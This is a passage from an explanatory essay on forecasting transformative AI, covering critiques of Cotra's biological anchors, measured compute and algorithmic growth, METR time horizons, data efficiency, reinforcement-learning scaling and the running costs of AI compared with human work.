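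If the right figure is 10^22 instead of 10^15, the lifetime anchor rises by seven orders of magnitude, which adds 7 years to the wait when effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. The neural network anchors rise by more, because a model that does more computation per second also has more parameters, and so needs more training examples. If the examples increase in proportion to the parameters, the requirement rises by 14 orders of magnitude. That adds 14 years at one order a year and 35 years at Cotra's rate of 0.4.

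Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2021 that no estimate based on the brain could be the right measure of the computation AGI requires. He observed that nobody would forecast AGI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because computers and brains use power differently. He thinks they also use computation differently, so the requirement depends on the algorithm, and nobody knew which algorithm would work. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay on the dispute, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander found this argument especially persuasive against the evolution anchor, because evolution and laboratory research are such different ways of designing something.

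Yudkowsky wrote his critique as a dialogue, in which Open Philanthropy replies that the model already contains a term for better algorithms. He answers that the important advances are changes of paradigm, which a steady halving time cannot represent. No one could have bought a working aeroplane in 1900 at any price, but by 1920 they were for sale. In the formula, an advance of that kind would shrink the gap by several orders of magnitude at once, without first showing up in the growth rate.

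A later criticism makes the anchors look even weaker. Cotra had estimated that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026) passed on a comment by David Schneider-Joseph, who pointed out that her evidence included comparisons of artificial kidneys with real ones and solar panels with leaves, as well as how much computation a graphics chip does per watt. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. But the forecast counts algorithmic progress from 2020, and at Cotra's own rate, twenty years of progress is worth about 2.4 orders of magnitude, nearly the whole 2.5-order adjustment.

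### The inputs after five years

By 2026 there was enough data to check the forecast growth rates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of her model, had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Their forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close. They had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency tripled each year. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

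GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. If growth is 3.6 times a year, that gap closes in about 21 years, around 2041. At 10.7 times a year, it closes in 11, around 2031. Cotra's date was later than 2041 because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

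Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her chief source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less, which meant the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can tune a method to a fixed test but not to a transformative model that nobody has built yet. Her adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the error in this input. The study accounts for the rest, because a 16-month halving is a gain of only 1.7 times a year. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that efficiency improves far more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have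 already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones.

Among the early critics, the blogger Nostalgebraist came closest to finding the fault when he remarked in passing that Cotra's algorithm forecast came from a single paper on image classifiers. His main argument was that her elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander thinks this was wrong, since that was one of several assumptions and the result also depended on the rest of the calculation. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research noted that Cotra had entered growth rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the final distribution too narrow. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

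In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that Cotra had started with a date and chosen inputs to fit it. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed another input to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little room to choose because only one suitable study existed. The reader answered that she had room elsewhere, since she listed about five changes when she shortened her timeline in 2022, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Neither side can prove its case, but a model with this many adjustable inputs could have supported a range of dates in 2020.

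Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, and he looks right about that, but his reason, that a new paradigm would bring it, has held up less well. Alexander sees no new paradigm since 2020, only a change of pace around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. His view gives Cotra's anchors slightly too much credit, because the gains from long reasoning come from the compute used to run a model, which the anchors' formula leaves out.

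Cotra's errors look smaller next to those of other forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 89 experts. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's inputs.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
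|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' numbers, the median forecast from Cotra's model moves from 2050 to about 2090. The largest single cause is their forecast of slower growth in spending. Some of the disagreement arises because the tournament's questions used retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra only on algorithms, and even that forecast was slower than Epoch AI's estimate from past data, which was that the compute needed for a given performance halves every nine months.

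The superforecasters' spending forecast proved too low almost at once. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $60 million, already more than the superforecasters had forecast for the end of 2024. Hadshar repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of biology, and the growth of spending again mattered most. Epoch AI expected spending to grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%. The superforecasters' lower spending growth and slower algorithmic progress together moved the model's median from 2036 to 2065. Many of the tournament's teams had started from the cost of training at the time and applied a modest multiple, whereas Cotra had asked how much a company would pay if it thought a transformative model was within reach.

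### From brains to benchmarks

Cotra's formula assumes that AI doesn't affect how fast algorithms improve. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept her requirement but let AI affect its own development. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute is needed to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. As the automated share rises, more research gets done, algorithms improve faster, and the next tasks can be automated sooner. In the example with a gap of 6 orders of magnitude, if this feedback doubled the pace after the first three, the wait would fall from 6 years to 4.5. With the settings Davidson chose, the model gave 2040.

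Epoch AI's GATE model works similarly and gives 2034 with its median settings. Cotra had to guess how much companies would be willing to pay, while GATE calculates investment based on what automation is expected to earn.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025 bases its requirement on a time horizon instead of the brain. By then forecasters could observe what models did at each level of effective compute. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the 50% horizon on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The forecasters extend this trend to the horizon they think is needed for an "automated coder", a system that can replace a company's entire programming staff. They then adjust for slower growth in compute, for research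 that AI speeds up, and for the chance that each doubling is easier than the last.

This replaces a guess about brains with a guess about horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. At that rate, the lower requirement brings the automated coder only about six months closer, but the faster doubling also helped move his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

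Cotra, who now works at METR, was too cautious again in January 2026, when she forecast a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. She reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by early March METR had already measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, although it had so few long tasks to test that the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November 2026, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect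 a system that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

They used several methods to reach this forecast. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also reran the old model, kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got February 2027. That date deserves the least trust, because it rests on a small share of the simulations from a model in which METR's estimate had been unlikely. The extrapolations don't have this weakness, but they depend on a rapid trend that began recently.

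### If compute growth slows

All of these dates depend on compute continuing to grow, and its growth may slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%, and said they expected training compute to grow more slowly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out how such a slowdown would affect AI time horizons.

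They start from two equations. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A:

Y = F(AC)

Algorithms improve through experiments, and experiments need compute of their own, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Eventually, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Since the time horizon and total research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

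This lengthens the wait in the flat-spending example. With s at 0.4 and h at 0.1, compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms improve by another 0.5. If spending stops growing, compute grows by only 0.1. The simple formula keeps algorithmic progress at 0.5, which gives the 10-year wait. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress also falls towards 0.1, and the wait approaches 30 years. In practice the wait would be somewhat shorter, because algorithmic progress would take several years to slow down.

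A check of the first equation used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, and a common slope explained about 91% of the variation. However, most of the horizons were converted from scores on other tests, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. The check also did not test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, which is the assumption behind the long delays.

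One forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. It predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. For 80% reliability on the same tasks, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed falls in the years of slower growth.

These delays can be much longer than some observers expect. In the same discussion on Astral Codex Ten, someone replying to a reader who feared a financial crash argued that Google or another rich company would buy its rivals' data centres cheaply and carry on, with a delay of perhaps a year or two. With a gap of 3 orders of magnitude, flat spending does cause a two-year delay if algorithms improve at the old rate, but the delay could be as long as 12 years if algorithmic progress depends on growing compute.

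Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main equation, so faster research by AI cannot make up for scarce compute. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, a runaway acceleration in which AI keeps improving its own software on the same hardware. METR's estimate for Anthropic counts against this version of the model, because it cannot represent a speed-up that comes from AI doing research. An appendix adds labour as a second input. If AI can supply that labour, algorithms may keep improving quickly when compute growth slows. How quickly depends on how far good judgement about which experiments to run can replace running more of them.

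## How much data and practice a system needs

Forecasts of when training will become affordable mostly leave out the cost of data. Cotra's neural network anchors include the number of training examples, but she uses that number only to calculate compute and omits the price of collecting the examples. For some work, the examples cost far more than the chips, or nobody can get many of them.

*Data efficiency* is how much a system learns from a given number of examples or trials. Researchers usually express it as a ratio between two methods. If a new method learns as much from 200 million tokens as the old one does from 400 million, it is twice as data-efficient.

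How much a system's need for data and practice matters depends on what is scarce. Existing text is easy to copy, but the supply is limited and grows slowly. Feedback on long tasks is scarce because a model has to finish the task, such as building a whole payment site, before anyone can check whether the result works. Some knowledge is available from only one source, such as how a particular bank's old software behaves or how a particular patient responds to a drug. No public text describes these things, and one bank or one patient can provide only a limited number of examples.

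The common claim that AI "could learn this with enough data" can be true in principle but useless in practice when the data are expensive or slow to collect, or do not exist. Suppose a method needs 1,000 two-week trials to find the right dose of a drug for one patient. Collecting the data would take about 38 years, whereas a doctor who needs five trials would finish in ten weeks.

### The words a child hears

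*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, used even more. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, puts its training data at about 10^13 tokens. At three words to four tokens, that is about 7.5 trillion words, or 75,000 times what a child needs.

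Children also look at things and talk to people, which might explain why they need so few words. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, gives some evidence. Its main tracks limit entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. It has also had a track for multimodal models, which learn from more than text, and another in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry in the interaction track beat the entries in the main 100-million-word track, and no multimodal entry beat the organisers' own baselines. These are small models from a competition, so the result is weak evidence about what children gain from sight and conversation. But it does show that adding them to a language model isn't an easy way to close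 the gap.

### Counting evolution and sharing

Evolution gives children a head start by shaping their brains, but the genome is too small to hold enough information to make up for the words they don't hear. If the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, as Byrnes suggests, then evolution's contribution is a learning algorithm. Ege Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) argues from the size of the genome that this algorithm takes up much less than 100 megabytes. GPT-4's training text would fill tens of terabytes, more than a hundred thousand times as much. Evolution must therefore have given children a much better way of learning.

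Finding that way of learning may have taken a very large amount of computation. Erdil uses thermodynamics to set an upper limit of 10^45 FLOP on evolution's search. He guesses that AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total by early 2025, and expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount they need is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between the total so far and the limit, they have a 16% to 20% chance of reaching it by 2030. Erdil halves the 20% figure to 10% because the model may be wrong. The estimate depends mostly on the assumption of equal likelihood, which has little support beyond the lack of a better one.

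Erdil thinks the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is well above 10%, because developers can use a worse algorithm than evolution's and make up for it with more training. The extra training is practical because a developer trains a model once and then copies it, while every child has to learn language from the beginning. Divided among 100 million users, GPT-4's 7.5 trillion words of training text come to 75,000 each, about the length of a novel.

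This works for anything that all the users need, such as English or a programming language. It doesn't help with the bank's old software, because only that bank would use the examples. A developer who wants a model to learn that software needs either a learning method closer to the child's or a bank willing to pay for a great many examples.

### One bit per attempt

Language models get most of their knowledge from *pre-training*, in which they learn to predict the next token in existing text. Developers use *reinforcement learning* (RL) to make them better at long tasks. The model attempts a task, a check scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Ord argues that RL gives a model very little information for the compute it uses.

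A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Every token in pre-training provides some information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, seeing which one comes next provides at most about 16 bits. The surrounding text usually makes the next token fairly predictable, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

A pass-or-fail result provides, on average,

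H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the model's chance of passing. This is never more than 1, and reaches 1 only when p is one half. Suppose that an attempt at the payment site takes a million tokens. If the model passes half the time, each result provides one bit, while a million tokens of pre-training provide about 3 million. If the model passes one time in a hundred, the average result provides only 0.08 bits. The length of the attempt does not appear in the formula, so an attempt that takes twice as many tokens gives half as much information per token.

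Models do make attempts of this length. Early versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and a later version used 23,000. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens for each software task, and Ord guesses that about a million of those were output tokens. He concludes that the shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

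He also points out that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn less from either method. Developers can raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit. If 20 separate tests check the payment site, the results could provide up to 20 bits, though that is still only one bit per 50,000 tokens. Bits also differ in value. Whether a site takes payments correctly matters more to a web developer than the exact wording of a forum comment.

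### How well reinforcement learning scales

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) looks for this weakness in published results. It uses two OpenAI charts that show how o1, the company's first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics competition. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for RL training raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart fits this estimate. It shows the score rising from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much RL compute.

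Ord then estimates how much more compute it would take to repeat the improvement from one GPT model to the next. Each of those improvements had required about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Earlier research suggested that using about 1,000 times as much compute per answer would have a similar effect. RL seems to need twice as many orders of magnitude as that, so he estimates that RL alone would need 1,000,000 times as much compute.

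Reinforcement learning (RL) was still good value at first because developers had used so little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, ten times as much RL raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, ten times as much RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. In a November 2025 version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord allows for another jump or two in reasoning ability from 10 or 100 times more RL, but expects cheap gains to end there. Further gains from compute would then come mainly from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use.

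Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of RL's benefit comes through longer reasoning, but doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord read his slopes off a few points on charts from one company. Epoch AI also objects that the compute axes had no numbers, but OpenAI released another version with relative numbers that confirm his reading. Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the RL algorithm. In a study at much smaller scale, one RL method improved scores more than twice as fast per order of magnitude as a common alternative. If OpenAI made a similar improvement, the 10,000 would fall to about 100. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL efficiently while it was a tiny part of the budget.

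Epoch AI adds that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of reasoning. Longer answers cannot substitute for RL on those tasks, so Ord's comparison understates the benefit of RL.

There is also a gap between Ord's two arguments. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as some other method, its curve on a logarithmic chart would move to the right but keep the same slope. A shallower slope means that learning becomes less efficient as training goes on, which could happen if attempts get longer. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many attempts. That would halve the slope. If longer attempts are the cause, training on shorter pieces of a task could partly fix the problem wherever somebody can check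 the pieces separately.

### Getting more from the same text

Text for pre-training is also becoming scarce relative to compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold each year. At those rates, there would be about a third more text and a million times more compute after ten years. Researchers have therefore started to test how much extra compute can improve a model trained on a fixed amount of text.

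The simplest method is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises a result from 2023: up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, worthwhile gains continue to about 16, and they end at 40. In the formula behind that result, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, extra passes can never raise the effective amount of data above a ceiling. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that the ceiling is lower for larger models and for models that already have plenty of data. In their version,

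effective data = D × [1 + R(1 − e^(−r/R))]

where D is the amount of fresh text, r is the number of extra passes, and R sets the ceiling. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens of fresh text per parameter, their fitted constants make R about 4. Four passes are then worth 3.1 times the original text, sixteen are worth 4.9 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 5. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the same constants give a ceiling of about 2.5 times the original text, although the largest model they trained had only 600 million.

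Kim and colleagues trained models on just 200 million tokens and found that after too many passes through the data, the models predicted new text worse because they had begun to memorise. They fixed this by strengthening weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual level, which made training up to 2.29 times as data-efficient. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions (an *ensemble*) raised the figure to 5.17 times.

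Both figures are projections to models of unlimited size, and the second also assumes an unlimited number of them. The researchers' best actual ensemble had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard method, compared with 2.09 times for the best single model. With the paper's usual settings, each model in an ensemble makes twice as many passes over the data as a model trained alone, so the extra gain took about ten times the training compute. An ensemble of five also takes five times as much compute to run. The researchers showed that a single small model can avoid most of that extra compute by training on text generated by an ensemble, and that it kept 83% of the benefit of an ensemble of eight.

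Their largest gain came from training an existing model further in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, slightly more than the 39.2% of a single model that used 73 billion. The researchers call this a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. But the single model used poor settings from an earlier project. With 4 billion tokens, changing one of those settings, the number of examples processed at a time, accounted for about four of the ten points gained.

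Weak baselines have misled researchers before. Some studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, learn more from scarce text than models that predict the next token. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that most of this advantage disappeared when both types were trained with strong weight decay. Hiding some words from a next-token model during training still helped, but only about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

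Another approach is to have a model rewrite the training text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, found that rephrasing each document up to 32 times raised data efficiency by a factor of 1.48, after which the gains levelled off. Splitting each document into parts and inserting written reasoning between them raised efficiency by a factor of 1.80. The model that wrote the new text had learned from far more than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so some of its knowledge may have passed into that text.

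Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, largely removed that problem. They trained the rewriting model on the same 5 billion tokens as the final model and made the two models the same size. The only outside input was 1,000 sample documents rewritten by a stronger model. Mixing the rewrites into the training data still beat the best result from repeating the original text alone at every model size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. So a model can learn more from a text by training on new versions of it, even when those versions contain almost no new information.

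Researchers disagree about whether training on rewritten text works for large models. Qin and colleagues project that paraphrasing stops being effective at about 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues trained a model with 22 billion parameters, and it predicted text better when 32% of its training data were rewrites. However, natural text was plentiful in that experiment. The rewrites also came from an external model that had been trained on much more computer code, and about a third of the average improvement was on code. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rewriting can replace missing text at that scale.

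Excluding the mathematics result, using these methods is equivalent to having between 1.3 and about 5 times as much text. A fivefold gain is less than one order of magnitude, and the gap between models and children is at least three. If compute grows fourfold each year and developers increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, the need for text doubles each year and would outgrow a 5.17-fold gain in less than two and a half years. These estimates assume that the gains carry over to the largest models. Kim and colleagues tested their methods on up to 1.6 billion tokens, and GPT-4's training text was about 6,000 times larger.

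### Which work comes first

Erdil and Ord disagree about the pace of progress but largely agree about the order in which AI will master different kinds of work. Erdil expects AI to reach human level first where it has the most data and where evolution helped people least, so he places scientific reasoning ahead of perception and movement. Ord expects RL to greatly improve AI in the areas developers train for and much less elsewhere, so that high scores on chosen tests mean less than they used to. On either view, work whose results are inexpensive to get and can be checked should come early, and work in which each trial is slow or expensive should come later.

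Money can't always make up for slow trials. Suppose a model needs 100 rounds of practice, each made up of many attempts run at the same time, and the developer adjusts the model after every round. If each attempt takes an hour, as a programming exercise might, training takes about four days. If each attempt takes a month, training takes more than eight years, however many computers the developer owns.

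The record in 2026 fits this order fairly well. In mathematics, software can check a formal proof step by step with little computation, and that year Claude found the new method for 3SUM and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In programming, where tests quickly show whether code works, METR's estimate of the time horizon reached about 12 hours by March. AI agents were less impressive at open-ended research, where good judgement matters and feedback comes slowly. In mid-2026 they still seemed to do better than human researchers on small budgets and worse on large ones.

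The mathematical results also count against the most pessimistic version of the information argument. There weren't thousands of refutations of famous hypotheses to train on, so the model must have carried over skills from other material, including shorter problems. Ord's calculation limits what a model can learn from each long attempt, but a model can become good at long tasks without learning mainly from long attempts. If this happens often in other fields, slow feedback will delay automation by less than the example of 100 rounds suggests.

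Skills carry over less easily when success depends on facts that nobody has recorded. A model that reasons well about chemistry may propose a better drug, but finding out whether it helps patients takes as long as their bodies take to respond. A simulation could give quicker feedback and let developers run millions of attempts, but showing that it predicts what happens in real patients would first require slow trials.

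## What AI work costs to run compared with human work

Running costs recur with each task, unlike the costs of training and data, so they largely determine whether a client who wants a payment site should hire a person or use AI. Researchers have measured these costs mainly for programming, and they disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper or more expensive relative to people. The comparison is difficult partly because most systems do better when the user spends more, so no system has a single running cost for a task.

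### Scores depend on spending

In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) describes each system by a curve s(x), its score on a task after spending x. People have such curves too, and an ordinary test result is one point on a curve. Suppose a model builds a working payment site in 10% of attempts with a budget of $1 per attempt, 40% with $10 and 45% with $100. A tester who allows $1 will call the model weak, and one who allows $100 will call it fairly good. Neither tester would learn that most of the gain comes from the first $10.

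McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, plotted curves like these at the UK's AI Security Institute. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five tests of programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Such tests usually allow a tenth to a thousandth of that. They also used the institute's earlier cybersecurity results. Larger token budgets substantially raised scores on tests of cybersecurity, mathematics, command-line work and expert knowledge. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. Tests with small budgets therefore increasingly understate what the best models can do when cost is not a limit.

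The curves leave out the cost of checking the work. In half of the runs on the five main tests, the testers told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. A client who orders a payment site has no answer key and must pay somebody to test it.

The best-known case of a high score at a high price is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024. It was tested on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid. At a cheaper setting, o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles. With 172 times as much compute, it solved 87.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had paid people about $5 per puzzle. It first estimated that o3 cost around $3,000 per puzzle at the higher setting. In 2025 it raised the estimate to around $30,000, because OpenAI had never set a price for that version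 of o3 and the foundation had decided that the price of o1-pro, a more expensive model, was a better guide.

The cost ratio was therefore somewhere between 600 and 6,000, so the result showed that o3 could solve the puzzles, but not at anything close to human cost. A year later the foundation reported that GPT-5.2 Pro, another OpenAI model, had solved 90.5% of the puzzles for about $12 each. It compared this with a cost of $4,500 for o3, a third figure for the same run. The $12 is still more than twice what the foundation had paid people per puzzle.

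Attention has since moved to harder versions of the test, such as ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. In late July 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 held the top score of 30.2%, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had scored 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Here too, comparing the model with a paid human player requires knowing how much it cost to achieve that score.

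### The price of a success

A client pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the client needs 1/p attempts on average. The expected cost is then

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / p

Erol and colleagues, whose work METR reviews, call the cost per success, excluding checking, the "cost-of-pass". Checking often adds more to the cost than the attempt itself. Suppose an attempt at one page of the payment site costs $3 in computing, and a developer charges $20 to check it. Each working page then costs $46 at a success rate of 50% and $230 at a rate of 10%. If computing were free, these figures would fall only to $40 and $200.

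The formula assumes two things that are often false. One is that attempts are independent. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of the pages clients want and always fails on the other half. Its success rate is 50%, but a second attempt never helps. The client should try the model once on each page and then hire a developer for the failures. If the developer charges $200 a page, the average cost per page is $23 for the attempt plus half of $200, or $123.

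The other condition is that somebody recognises the failures. AlphaCode, a programming model that DeepMind presented in 2022, solved almost no problems at the first attempt, more than 15% with a thousand attempts and more than 30% with a million. Retrying works in programming because tests can cheaply identify a working program. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that where no automatic check exists, common ways of choosing among many answers, such as taking the most frequent one, stop improving after several hundred attempts. More spending then produces correct answers that nobody can identify. A client who accepts a broken payment site also loses orders, a cost the formula leaves out.

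### What METR's time horizons measure

Most of the evidence on how running costs are changing comes from METR's tests of time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of several files probably holds a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the longest, repairing a neural network after somebody has scrambled part of it, takes a specialist about eight hours.

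David Rein of METR described how the group times people to Filan (2026), in *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR recruits people with relevant expertise and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so that one very slow person does not dominate the average. For some tasks it estimates the time instead. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

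where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon. The model itself may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

METR wants to measure the best performance a model can reach, so it lets the model continue until more spending no longer helps. The horizon therefore measures capability regardless of cost, though the cost may be low.

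### Ord's hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord defines a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by that horizon. If the horizon and the cost of such a task both triple in a year, AI costs the same relative to people as before. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the best models become less cost-competitive with people even as they become more capable.

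Ord could not answer the question from METR's total spending, because METR deliberately spends more than a model needs. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows how each model's horizon rises with the budget per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so every fixed hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of one. For each model, Ord found the cheapest of these lines that touches the curve and called the point of contact the "sweet spot". Past that point, the horizon grows more slowly than spending. The "saturation point" is much further along the curve, where another 10% of spending extends the horizon by only 1%.

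At the task lengths where each model was cheapest per hour, costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Hourly costs were much higher on longer tasks. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour at the point where more spending brought little further improvement. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. If that rate applies to each attempt, one attempt by o3 at a 1.5-hour task costs $525. Half of the attempts fail, so each success costs $1,050 on average, compared with $180 for the engineer.

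Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that METR's trend came partly from growth in spending that could not continue. If so, what is possible in principle will move further ahead of what is economical, and practical uses will fall further behind the trend.

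Ord acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that some of them gave their answers only when the budget ran out, which made their curves jump at the end. He also noted that OpenAI's models looked suspiciously expensive, and that METR had only estimated their costs, using those of the older o1. OpenAI's list price for a million tokens of output was $60 for o1 and $10 for GPT-5, so this difference alone could make GPT-5 look six times too expensive. Epoch AI added that every model in the comparison was among the best available at its release, so the analysis leaves out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later.

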